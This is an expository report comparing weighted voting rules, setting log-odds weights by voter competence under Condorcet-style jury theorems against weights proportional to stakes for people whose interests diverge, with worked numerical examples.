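# Weighting votes by competence or by stake: what each rule maximizes and whether the two can be combined

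## Voting weights, competence and stakes: the terms and the question

In weighted voting, some people's votes count for more than others'. Company shareholders vote this way, usually with one vote per share. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) adds the example of the European Union's Council of Ministers, where Germany had 29 votes at the time and Malta had three. Formal theorists have two main answers to how large the weights should be. Some give more weight to voters who judge more accurately, and others to voters who have more to gain or lose from the decision. Each camp can prove that its weights are the best ones, even though the two sets of weights differ.

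Suppose seven households share a well that is running dry. They can deepen it, lay a pipe to the town's supply, or put up a tank for rainwater. One of the seven is a hydrogeologist who lives alone, has sold her house and leaves next month. She votes to deepen the well. Two households grow vegetables for a living and could lose most of a year's income in a dry summer, and they vote for the pipe. The other four vote for the tank, which is cheapest and would leave them slightly better off. The same choices produce a different winner under each of three rules. With one vote per household, the tank wins with four votes out of seven. If the hydrogeologist's vote outweighs all the rest because nobody else knows anything about groundwater, the households deepen the well. If each household has votes in proportion to what it stands to gain or lose, say three for each grower, one for each of the four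 and none for the hydrogeologist, the pipe wins by six to four.

### The terms

Most of the theory compares options two at a time. A *weighted majority rule* is a rule for choosing between two options: add up the weights of the votes on each side and pick the heavier side. Simple majority rule is the special case in which all the weights are equal. (Berndt Rasmussen keeps the name for the version with weights in proportion to stakes. Writers on juries and committees use it for any weights, and the wider use is more convenient here.)

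*Competence*, written p, is the probability that a voter votes for the right option. A voter who flips a coin has p = 0.5. "Right" can mean either right for everybody or better for the voter herself, and a figure for competence is of little use unless one knows which is meant. The hydrogeologist may be right nine times in ten about where the water is, but no better than her neighbours at working out what suits her own household.

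A person's *stake*, written s, is how much difference it makes to her interests which of two options is chosen. *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), a paper by Brighouse and Fleurbaey, is the main source for this idea. It takes interests to mean human flourishing and not just money, and on its account feeling strongly doesn't by itself give a person a larger stake. Stakes are specific to a pair of options. Someone can have a large stake in the choice between A and B and almost none in the choice between B and C, so assigning her a "medium" stake in all three would be wrong for both pairs. A stake also has a size but no direction. Knowing that the growers have a lot to lose doesn't tell anyone which way they will vote, so a group that knows all the stakes still has to hold the vote.

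*Expected welfare* is the sum of people's gains from the chosen option, averaged over whatever is uncertain. Berndt Rasmussen gives a small example. Abby, Beth and Charlie must decide whether to eat out or cook at home. Abby and Beth would each be slightly better off eating out. Charlie is nearly broke, can't afford enough to eat at a restaurant, and has three times as much at stake as either of them. If eating out counts as zero and Abby and Beth each have one unit at stake, staying in is worth +3 to Charlie and −1 to each of the others, a total of +1. With equal votes, the friends eat out; with votes in proportion to stakes, they stay in. If Charlie has a one-in-five chance of misjudging what is good for her and voting to eat out, the stake-weighted vote yields +1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its expected welfare is 0.8.

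### What a weight does

If Charlie's vote has a weight of 3 and Abby's and Beth's have a weight of 1 each, Charlie decides the outcome however the other two vote. Charlie is therefore a dictator for this one decision. Weights of 100, 1 and 1 would give exactly the same rule. If the weights are 2, 2 and 1, any two voters outweigh the third, so the rule is simple majority, and the voter with a weight of 1 has as much influence as each of the others.

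A voter's weight matters only through the coalitions it allows to win. With three voters and no possibility of a tie, the only possible rules are dictatorship and simple majority. The voter with the largest weight decides alone if that weight exceeds the sum of the other two; otherwise, any two voters who agree decide the outcome.

How much influence a given weight confers also depends on the other voters' weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote facing three others who have two each. Any two of the heavier voters have four votes against at most three, so the fourth voter never affects the result. With only two heavier voters, any two of the three voters would form a majority, and the voter with one vote would have as much power as the others. This is a problem for anyone who wants *power* to be proportional to something. Brighouse and Fleurbaey respond by applying their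 principle to the voting weights rather than to a measure of how often a voter can swing the result, and they add that the two are nearly equivalent in large electorates.

Groups of more than three can also use rules in between. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman discuss five voters whose weights are in the ratio 3, 3, 1, 1, 1. The two heavy voters decide the outcome if they agree, and otherwise a majority of the three light voters decides it.

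### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result about competence and voting is one that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns equal votes, and it is the baseline for everything later writers have proved about unequal ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the assumptions:

- there are two options, and exactly one of them is correct;
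- each voter has the same probability p of voting for the correct one, and p is above one half;
- the voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

Given these, the probability that a simple majority is correct rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If three voters each have p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right in both cases, so its competence is 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter. The majority does better because it can still be right when one voter is wrong. With better voters, its competence rises quickly as the group grows. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, note that a majority of thirteen voters at 0.8 already exceeds 0.99. When p is below one half, the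 majority does worse than a single voter. Three voters at 0.4 make a majority that is right only 35.2 percent of the time, and adding more voters like them lowers that figure.

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to believe. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other in the booth, but they have usually read the same reports and heard the same witnesses, and evidence that misleads one of them tends to mislead many. Grofman and colleagues give an example in which each voter is right with probability p = 0.6 when judging alone, but follows a single opinion leader one time in five. If the leader is right, every other voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the majority of a large group will almost certainly be right too. If the leader is wrong, that probability falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is under one half, so the majority will almost certainly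 be wrong. A very large group is then right about 60 percent of the time, as often as its leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry accordingly rejects the conclusion that huge groups become infallible, but keeps the more modest one that larger groups tend to do better.

The best rule also depends on how unequal the voters' competences are, and the point about coalitions applies here too. Grofman and colleagues consider three independent voters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. A simple majority of them is right 67.3 percent of the time, so the group does better to let the best voter decide alone. If the weakest voter's competence rises from 0.55 to 0.65, a simple majority is right 71.9 percent of the time, which beats the best voter and makes equal votes the best rule. Weighting seems to matter less in large groups. In the simulations in *One person, one weight*, the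 most accurate weights almost always picked the same option as a simple majority.

### Shared answers and separate interests

Condorcet's theorem applies only to what this report calls *shared-answer cases*, in which one option is right for everyone and the votes are evidence about which one it is. A criminal jury is the standard example. The defendant either committed the crime or didn't, every juror wants the verdict to match the facts, and if jurors disagree, it is because at least one of them has misread the evidence. In a *separate-interests case*, such as the dinner with Abby, Beth and Charlie, different options may be best for different people, and each vote is evidence about the voter's own interest.

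Berndt Rasmussen tells them apart by imagining that every voter perceives perfectly what she is voting on. Jurors would then all vote the same way, but diners might still vote differently, because eating out really is better for Abby and worse for Charlie.

If one option is right for everyone, then everyone benefits when the group finds it more often, even if some members gain more than others from a correct decision. When interests diverge, every voter can judge their own interest correctly and the result can still be bad, because two people with little to gain can outvote one with a great deal to lose. One can extend Condorcet's reasoning to voters who each track their own interest by defining the collectively right option as the one that is best for most of them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this counts only how many people an option suits, when it might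 also matter how much it suits them.

Some decisions involve both a question with a correct answer and a conflict of interests. The choice between convicting and acquitting has a correct answer, but the economist and philosopher Franz Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, warns that this assumption is more doubtful for a choice between two political candidates. Voters may be judging which candidate would serve the public good, or they may be saying which would serve them. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models a mixed case, an election in which one alternative is plainly correct in some states of the world, voters' interests conflict in others, and no voter knows which state obtains. He identifies circumstances in which even a very large electorate under majority rule doesn't become certain to decide correctly. The seven households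 face a similar mixture. Whether a deeper shaft would strike water has one answer, which the hydrogeologist is best placed to give, but whether a reliable supply is worth the price of a pipe may have a different answer for the growers than for their neighbours.

### Two grounds for unequal votes

The best-known defence of extra votes for better judges is in John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), written long before the theorems about them. Mill held that everyone ought to have a voice but that an equal voice was "a totally different proposition". He wanted additional votes for the educated, and since no national examination existed, he suggested rough substitutes: a university degree, membership of a profession, or some years of success in a skilled or supervisory occupation. He thought wealth an odious test, and wanted voluntary examinations through which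 the poorest person could earn the same privilege. He also limited the power of coalitions, insisting that the extra votes must never let the privileged voters, or the class they mostly came from, outweigh the rest of the community.

In *What justifies electoral voice?*, Jonathan Turner (2024) distinguishes three reasons Mill gave for plural votes: they would protect against laws made in the interest of one class, tell society that intellectual excellence is worth pursuing, and give more influence to opinions that are more likely to be right. Only the last is an argument from competence in the sense of the jury theorem. Turner also notes that Mill gives a different reason why nobody should go without a vote, which is that each person has an interest in public affairs. Taken by itself, that reason leads more naturally to votes in proportion to the size of the interest than to votes in proportion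 to education.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead hold that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", and they reject Mill's scheme outright. They argue that technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests, or any particular inclination to advance them. Experts should have their influence during the discussion, by persuading people who then cast their own votes. On this view, equal votes in a general election are acceptable because citizens' stakes in it are roughly equal.

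The two positions are closer than this suggests. Mill confined his argument to joint concerns; where a matter affects only one of two people, he thought that person entitled to follow his own opinion, however much wiser the other might be. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that giving more power to the better informed may be acceptable when all the voters have a common interest. They and Mill disagree mostly about whether politics is a joint concern. Mill thought that national affairs were, and that better judgment in them serves everybody, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that interests diverge often enough for a wise voter's extra votes to become power over other people.

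The mathematics doesn't settle this disagreement, since each side has a theorem. If one option is right for everyone, the most accurate rule weights each voter by the logarithm of the odds that she is right. If people vote correctly for their own interests, weights equal to their stakes select the option with the larger total gain. Both sets of weights can fairly be called optimal, but only relative to the quantity each rule maximizes, and only under assumptions about what the votes are evidence of. The question is therefore what each rule maximizes.

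## A panel of judges with one right answer: weights by log-odds

Five judges must choose between two options, exactly one of which is right for everyone. Two judges pick the right option nine times in ten, the other three pick it six times in ten, and their errors are independent. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, compare three ways for the panel to decide. If one strong judge decides alone, the panel is right with probability 0.900. A simple majority does worse, at 0.877. A weighted majority that gives each strong judge a weight of 1/3 and each weak judge a weight of 1/9 does best, at 0.927.

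These weights are in the ratio 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 discussed earlier, so the weak judges decide the outcome only when the two strong judges disagree. Both strong judges are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a majority of the three weak judges, each right with probability 0.6, is then right with probability 0.648. The panel is therefore right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648 = 0.927.

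Under log-odds weights, judges who are wrong 40 percent of the time can help a panel do better than a single judge who is wrong only 10 percent of the time, because the weak judges affect the outcome only when the two strong ones disagree. Following either strong judge would then be no better than flipping a coin, whereas the majority of the weak judges is right 64.8 percent of the time. Under simple majority rule, the weak judges can also do harm. With probability 0.81 × 0.064 = 0.052, both strong judges are right, but all three weak ones are wrong and outvote them. The probability that three weak judges correctly outvote two mistaken strong ones is only 0.002.

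### Deriving the weights

Call the options A and B, and suppose that before anyone votes they are equally likely to be right. Once the votes are in, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives the odds on A:

odds on A = (probability of these votes if A is right) / (probability of these votes if B is right)

Statisticians call the fraction on the right-hand side a likelihood ratio. Because the judges err independently, the probability of the whole pattern of votes is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes. A judge with competence p votes for A with probability p if A is right and 1 − p if B is right, so her vote for A multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), and her vote for B divides them by the same number. That number is 9 for a strong judge and 1.5 for a weak one.

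If both strong judges vote for A and all three weak judges vote for B, the odds that A is correct are (9 × 9)/(1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 24 to 1. A simple majority would still choose B.

Voting rules add up weights and don't multiply them, but logarithms turn products into sums. After taking the logarithm of the odds, A is more likely to be right than B exactly when

sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over the voters for A > sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over the voters for B.

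This is a weighted majority rule with log-odds weights. It picks the more likely option for every possible pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often.

| Competence p | Odds p/(1 − p) | Log-odds weight | Accuracy margin 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 0.98 |

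(These are natural logarithms. Another base would rescale all the weights equally and leave the rule unchanged.)

For judges who are only slightly better than chance, the log-odds weight is about twice the accuracy margin, so weighting by either gives nearly the same rule. When some judges are very good, the two rules can pick different answers. Suppose one judge with accuracy 0.9 votes for A and five judges with accuracy 0.6 vote for B. Weighting by accuracy margin favours B by 1.0 to 0.8, while log-odds weights favour A by 2.20 to 2.03. A is more likely to be right, because the odds are 9 for the single judge and 7.6 for the other five combined. A sixth judge at 0.6 voting for B would make B the more likely answer.

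Many other sets of weights would give the five-member panel the same rule, because they let the same coalitions win. Shapley and Grofman mention 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. But a group can assign log-odds weights to each person once and for all, without knowing who else will sit on the panel. No other weights have this property, apart from a change of scale.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, brought the theorem into decision theory. They had in mind groups with "identical objectives" but different abilities, such as a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Shapley proved it independently, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace it to Neyman and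 Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weights for combining the answers of several language models.

The formula gives a negative weight to any voter who is wrong more often than right, which would be hard to defend in an election. A voter with p = 0.4 has a log-odds weight of −0.41, so her vote counts for the side she opposes. This makes sense statistically, because her vote is evidence that the other side is right. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, finds negative weights problematic in real life and uses weights with a ceiling and a minimum of 1. Such a rule gives up some accuracy so that nobody's vote counts against her own choice.

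### Priors and payoffs move only the threshold

So far A and B have been equally likely at the outset, and the two possible mistakes equally bad. According to Dietrich, Nitzan and Paroush dropped both assumptions in 1984. Let L(A) be what the group loses if A is right and it fails to choose A, and L(B) what it loses if B is right and it fails to choose B. Choosing A is better in expectation if the odds on A exceed L(B)/L(A). The odds on A are now the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so after taking logarithms the group should choose A when

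(weights for A) − (weights for B) > log(L(B)/L(A)) − log(prior odds on A).

Everything about the judges is on the left side of the inequality. Priors and payoffs affect only the threshold on the right, which the difference in weights must exceed. The threshold is zero when the priors are even and the losses are equal.

Suppose the five judges are a jury, with even prior odds on guilt, and they consider convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. They should convict only if the votes put the odds on guilt above 10 to 1, which is a threshold of log 10 = 2.30. If both strong jurors vote to convict, the odds are at least 24 to 1, which is the figure when all three weak jurors disagree. If the strong jurors split, the odds are at most 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.4 to 1. The best rule is therefore to convict if and only if both strong jurors vote to convict. The weak jurors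 still have weights of 0.41 each, but at this higher threshold their votes can never change the verdict.

Judges may also be better at recognizing one option than the other. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the example of a juror who believes strongly in the goodness of human nature and is therefore more reliable about innocent defendants than about guilty ones. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extended the theorem to such judges. Say the juror votes "guilty" with probability 0.6 when the defendant is guilty and 0.05 when the defendant is innocent. Her vote to convict multiplies the odds on guilt by 0.6/0.05 = 12, for a weight of 2.48. Her vote to acquit multiplies the odds on innocence by 0.95/0.4 = 2.4, for a weight of 0.87. Her vote to convict weighs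 more because it is rarer and gives the others more evidence. Priors and payoffs still affect only the threshold.

Since the weights don't depend on payoffs, it should be possible to justify them without mentioning payoffs. Dietrich does this with an axiom he calls Epistemic Monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the group chooses A after one pattern of votes, it must also choose A after any other pattern that makes A at least as probable. Applying the axiom doesn't require choosing a prior, because for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, the probability of A rises with the likelihood ratio. People with different priors will therefore agree on which of two patterns supports A more, even though they disagree about how probable A is after either one.

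Any rule that satisfies the axiom must choose A when the likelihood ratio is above some cutoff and B otherwise. If the votes are independent, the logarithm of that ratio is the sum of the judges' log-odds weights, with a plus sign for each vote for A and a minus sign for each vote for B. The axiom therefore yields the same weights as maximizing expected utility, but leaves the cutoff open. Jurors who disagree about how bad a wrongful conviction is can still agree on how much each juror's vote should count.

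The same argument works when judges report probabilities, which are more informative than votes. Suppose each judge reports a probability x that A is right and is well calibrated, meaning that when she reports 70 percent, A is right 70 percent of the time. Dietrich shows that the group should then add up log(x/(1 − x)) across the reports and compare the sum with a threshold. The group doesn't need to know any judge's competence, because each report already indicates how much confidence it deserves. But a judge who habitually overstates her confidence gets too much influence.

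### Why stakes drop out

Now let the people affected by the decision have different stakes. One option is still right for everyone, and person j gains s(j) if the group chooses it instead of the wrong one. If a voting rule is right with probability P, person j's expected gain is s(j) × P, measured from what she would have under the wrong option. Adding up over everybody gives

expected welfare = s(1) × P + s(2) × P + ... + s(n) × P = (total stakes) × P.

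The total stake is positive and no voting rule can change it, so the rule that maximizes P also maximizes expected welfare. When votes are independent and competences are known, that is the log-odds rule. How the stakes are divided among people makes no difference. If the five-member panel decides a matter with 100 units at stake, the log-odds rule yields 92.7 units on average, whether each judge has 20 units at stake, one of the weak judges has all 100, or all the stakes belong to people who have no vote.

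Each person's expected gain is proportional to P, so everyone with something at stake does best under the most accurate rule. The argument therefore doesn't depend on adding up different people's gains. A weak judge with 100 units at stake would want the strong judges to have the larger weights, just as a patient wants the surgeon to choose the operation.

This bears on organizations that give votes in proportion to holdings, such as decentralized autonomous organizations, which run largely on software and usually give their members one vote per token. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) argues that for some of them the right decision is arguably the one that maximizes the token's market price. If every holder wants only that, a large holder gains more from a good decision than a small one does, but the same decision is best for both. The size of a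 holding is then no reason in itself to give its owner more votes. It may be an indirect reason. Strnad also notes that small holders have little incentive to inform themselves, so large holders may judge better, in which case the reason to give them extra votes is their competence.

The proof assumes that each person loses the same amount from either kind of mistake. Suppose instead that a grower and her neighbour must decide whether to deepen a shared well. If there is water further down and they don't dig, the grower loses 9 units and the neighbour loses 1. If there is no water and they dig, each loses 3. They still agree that digging is right if there is water and wrong if there isn't. Their combined loss is 10 if they miss the water and 6 if they dig a dry hole, so digging maximizes expected welfare whenever the odds on water are above 3 to 5. But the grower would dig at any odds above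 1 to 3, while the neighbour would want odds above 3 to 1. Their stakes now affect the threshold, and they disagree about where to set it, but neither has a reason to want different weights for the people who advise them about the water.

### Votes that depend on one another

Everything above assumes independence, which Dietrich calls "quite radical", because it rules out any overlap in the evidence that the judges rely on.

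If the judges are not independent, these weights can make the group much less accurate. Suppose one judge is right with probability 0.9 and six others are each right with probability 0.6. If all seven are independent, the six weak judges rightly outweigh the strong one when they agree, by 2.43 to 2.20. But if the six have all read the same newspaper and always vote alike, their six votes contain no more information than one. A group that still gives each of them a weight of 0.41 will always follow them and be right only 60 percent of the time, although following the strong judge would make it right 90 percent of the time. The bloc should have a total weight of 0.41, or 0.07 per member. Strnad draws the same conclusion for 3,000 perfectly correlated voters, each of whom should have 1/3,000 of the weight of an independent voter.

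Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs so that votes may be correlated within a bloc but not between blocs. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often the bloc is right under that rule, and gives the bloc a log-odds weight as if it were a single voter. Shapley and Grofman expect this to work well even with small correlations between blocs. The procedure can be better than simple majority rule in ways that no set of individual weights could reproduce. In one of their examples, nine voters who are each right 60 percent of the time belong to three districts, and votes within each district are dependent. A simple majority of all nine is right with probability 0.886. If each district decides by majority and the group then follows the majority of districts, the probability is 0.905.

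When votes are not independent, the best rule may not be a weighted majority rule of any kind. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, an opponent has just enough resources to deceive one of three voters, and nobody knows which. The deceived voter is certain to be wrong, and each of the others is independently right with probability 0.8, so if all three agree, they must all be wrong. The majority is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A rule that follows the majority when the vote is two to one but reverses a unanimous vote is right with probability 0.68. Members of real committees are more likely to share their errors than to err in this pattern. Dietrich's cutoff on the likelihood ratio still applies without independence, but using it requires knowing the probability of every complete pattern of votes, which is hard to specify in practice.

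### Tactical voting and effort

Judges who want the right outcome may still have reason to vote against their own opinion. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich consider a committee of five in which two members are right with probability 0.65 and three with probability 0.8, and one option has a prior probability of 0.6. A first-best rule gives the two weaker members half a vote each, and the committee is then right with probability 0.902. With equal votes and honest voting, the probability is 0.890. The two weaker members can raise it to 0.896 if one always votes yes and the other always votes no, because their votes then cancel out and the other three decide.

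No voting tactic improves on honest voting when the committee uses the best weighted rule with the right threshold. If one did, the committee could collect honest votes, apply the tactic to them itself, and so outperform the best rule for honest votes, which is impossible. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no member can improve the outcome by voting differently while the others vote honestly. This argument assumes that all members have the same goal. A member who would benefit from the wrong decision has a reason to lie, and a large weight gives her lie more effect.

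The theorem takes each judge's competence as fixed, but people often have to spend time or money to become competent, and sharing a goal doesn't guarantee that they will. Takagi (2018), in *Weighted Voting and Information Acquisition in Committees*, models voters who are equally able and share the same interests. Equal votes are best if information is free, but if voters have to spend something to get it, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Giving some of them heavier votes can then make the group more accurate, because a person whose vote is more likely to matter has more reason to prepare. This can justify unequal weights even among people who started out equally competent, though Takagi finds that such weights may be optimal only when the cost of improving one's information is moderately high. A group that sets weights by past accuracy may therefore also affect how accurate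 its members are in the future.

### Competences known only from a test

In practice, nobody knows the values of p. Berend and Kontorovich first examine how well the log-odds rule does when the competences are known. They define the committee potential, Φ, as the sum over all judges of (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)). The probability that the group is wrong is at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]). This probability is therefore small if and only if Φ is large.

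A judge with competence 0.9 adds 0.88 to the potential and a judge with competence 0.6 adds 0.04, so about 22 weak judges contribute as much as one strong judge. The ratio of their weights is only 5.4, but the strong judge also votes for the right side more often. For the five-member panel, Φ is 1.88, and the bounds place the error between 0.00007 and 0.39, while the true figure is 0.073. Bounds that wide are of little use for a small panel, but they are useful for showing what happens as a committee grows.

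Now suppose the group has to estimate each judge's competence from m test questions with known answers, of which the judge gets k right. The obvious method is to replace p in the formula with k/m, but this can go badly wrong when m is small. A judge who gets five out of five has an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight, which makes her a dictator unless another judge also has a perfect score. A judge whose true competence is 0.6 gets five out of five about 8 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of the panel's three weak judges does so is 22 percent.

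In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2014) compare this method with two more cautious ones. The first uses the weight k/m − ½, a judge's estimated accuracy minus one half, which can't exceed 0.5. The second is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution over each judge's competence, described by α and β, and uses the weight log((α + k)/(β + m − k)). If every competence from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, α and β are both 1, and a judge with five out of five gets log 6 = 1.79 instead of infinity. Berend and Kontorovich prove that this rule is the most accurate if the prior is correct. Without a prior, no rule is best for all possible competences.

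They then ran two simulations with five experts. In the first, they chose the experts' competences to maximize the difference between accuracy-margin weights and true log-odds weights. Even so, the plain log-odds method did worse than accuracy-margin weights until each expert had answered about 13 test questions. In the second, they drew the competences at random between 0 and 1, and the log-odds method needed about 60 questions per expert to catch up. The Bayesian weights beat both throughout the second simulation. A group with short track records should therefore shrink its log-odds weights towards zero or use accuracy margins. Where no test questions exist, some methods estimate competence from how often voters agree.

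How much a group loses by counting votes equally depends on how much its members differ in accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) estimates this loss for panels of AI judges who are all only slightly better than chance, using a standard upper bound on the error of the form e^(−E). Switching from equal votes to log-odds weights raises E by about 2 × (number of judges) × (variance of their accuracies). For twenty judges, half at 0.55 and half at 0.65, the increase is 2 × 20 × 0.0025 = 0.1, which lowers the bound by about a tenth. If all the judges are equally accurate, weighting gains nothing, and errors in estimating the weights can only do harm.

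### People with opposed interests

Shapley and Grofman say their models don't apply when people's preferences diverge so far that they couldn't agree, even in principle, on what would make one option better. They add that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about a policy's consequences, and the theorem applies to those. Strnad explicitly assumes a shared objective, and notes that where there is no correct collective decision, voting is at least partly a way of aggregating preferences.

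The theorem applies only when the same option is right for everyone, because the proof about stakes multiplies everybody's stake by the same P, the probability that the group chooses that option. If A is better for one person and B for another, there is no such probability, and the total gain from A is the stakes of those it suits minus the stakes of those it doesn't. A voter who is right about her own interest 99 times in 100 provides excellent evidence about what suits her and none about what suits anyone else. Yet a log-odds weight of 4.6 would let her outvote eleven people who are each right about their own interests 60 percent of the time, even if she had almost nothing at stake.

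## A housing vote with unequal stakes: weights by interest

Cambridge, Massachusetts, has considered allowing taller buildings, which would add affordable housing but change the skyline and might cast shadows over existing homes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, imagine putting the proposal to a referendum. Ten percent of residents are renters who could lose their homes as rents rise, and each gains 100 units if the proposal passes. The other 90 percent are homeowners who worry about the value of their property, and each is better off by 1 unit if it fails. Everyone votes for the outcome that is better for them, and the proposal loses nine to one.

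For every 100 residents, passing the proposal is worth 10 × 100 = 1,000 units to the renters, and rejecting it is worth 90 × 1 = 90 units to the homeowners. Majority rule rejects the proposal, which leaves the city 910 units worse off than passing it would. If residents have votes in proportion to their stakes, the renters cast 1,000 votes and the homeowners 90, and the proposal passes.

Nobody in this referendum has made a mistake. If renters and homeowners are equally good at recognizing their own interests, their votes get equal log-odds weights, and the proposal still loses.

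Stake weights favour the proposal as long as a renter has more than nine times as much at stake as a homeowner, so the city would get the right answer even if it couldn't tell whether the ratio was 50 or 500. Flanigan and colleagues think such rough stakes are much easier to know than everyone's detailed preferences. Their examples include mask rules, which matter most to people with weak immune systems, and wheelchair ramps.

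### The theorem

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result for any number of options, which the group compares two at a time. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be an increasing function, the same one for everybody. In the choice between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that better serves her own interests, weighted majority rule ranks the options by F(x), the sum of f(I(x)) over all voters.

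The proof takes only a few lines. A person who is better off under x votes for x, and her weight is f(I(x)) − f(I(y)). A person who is better off under y votes for y with a weight of f(I(y)) − f(I(x)), and subtracting that weight is the same as adding f(I(x)) − f(I(y)). So every voter contributes the same expression to the margin, whichever way she votes:

(weights for x) − (weights for y) = sum of [f(I(x)) − f(I(y))] = F(x) − F(y).

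Option x wins exactly when F(x) is larger than F(y).

If f leaves every number unchanged, F is the plain sum of people's interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also allow f to be concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly. A given benefit then adds more to the sum when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Philosophers call this kind of standard prioritarian. Suppose f is the square root. A renter whose interests would rise from 4 to 9 has a weight of 3 − 2 = 1. A homeowner whose interests would fall from 121 to 100 also has a weight of 11 − 10 = 1, although she stands to lose 21 units and the renter to gain only 5. A more sharply curved f would give the renter more weight than the homeowner.

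With a concave f, poorer people will often have more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this may seem odd, but point out that older electoral systems also tied votes to property, giving more votes to people with more property. They leave open whether such a scheme would be a good remedy for an unequal society.

The group needs to choose f and decide what counts as an interest before it can assign votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this and say that stakes should come from a theory of social justice. People with different theories will therefore disagree about the weights. Log-odds weights avoid this problem, since they don't depend on payoffs.

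The theorem also requires people to vote for their own interests. For people who can't, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give some or all of their share to trustees. Other voters will vote for what they think is best for everybody, but this doesn't worry Brighouse and Fleurbaey, since on the whole these voters will add weight to the better option.

### Why cycles vanish

Say three people's interests under three options are as follows, with f leaving the numbers unchanged.

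| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Fay | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 4 |

With equal votes, A beats B because Dora and Fay prefer it, B beats C because Dora and Emil do, and C beats A because Emil and Fay do. This cycle is Condorcet's paradox. With stake weights, B beats A by 3 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and A beats C by 5 to 3, so the ranking is B, A, C, the same as the order of their totals. These weights cannot produce a cycle, because each margin is the difference between two options' totals, and a cycle would require A's total to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

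Brighouse and Fleurbaey blame the paradox on majorities with little at stake overriding minorities with more at stake. This happens twice here. Dora and Fay together have 2 units at stake when they outvote Emil, who has 3, and Emil and Fay together have 3 when they outvote Dora, who has 5.

The example also shows why the weights have to change from one pair of options to the next. Dora has 1 unit at stake between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. If each person had one fixed weight for all three votes, then, barring ties, the rule would be either simple majority or dictatorship. Neither can produce the right order, B, A, C, because simple majority produces a cycle and none of the three voters who could be dictator has that ranking.

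For a similar reason, a series of separate referendums can reject projects that would together benefit every voter. Suppose three neighbours vote on three projects, each of which would leave a different neighbour 3 units better off and the other two 1 unit worse off. With equal votes, each project loses by two to one, even though carrying out all three would leave each neighbour 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 unit better off. With stake weights, each project passes by 3 to 2.

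### One weight per voter

Ten options make 45 pairs, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede that working out separate stakes for each pair can be tedious. Flanigan and colleagues examine how much a group can achieve with only one weight per voter for the whole election. They judge a voting rule by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best option's total welfare to the winner's.

Without information about stakes, every rule that doesn't use a lottery has unlimited distortion. If one voter prefers A and another prefers B, either could have a million times as much at stake as the other, and their ballots would look the same. If each voter's weight equals the difference in value between her best and worst options, and the option with the largest total weight of first choices wins, the distortion is at most m, the number of options. For three or more options, no stake-weighted rule without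 a lottery can do better, and most of the other standard ones gain nothing from the weights. Lotteries can reduce the distortion to the order of √m. If the estimates of stakes are wrong by up to a factor of δ, the bound grows by the same factor.

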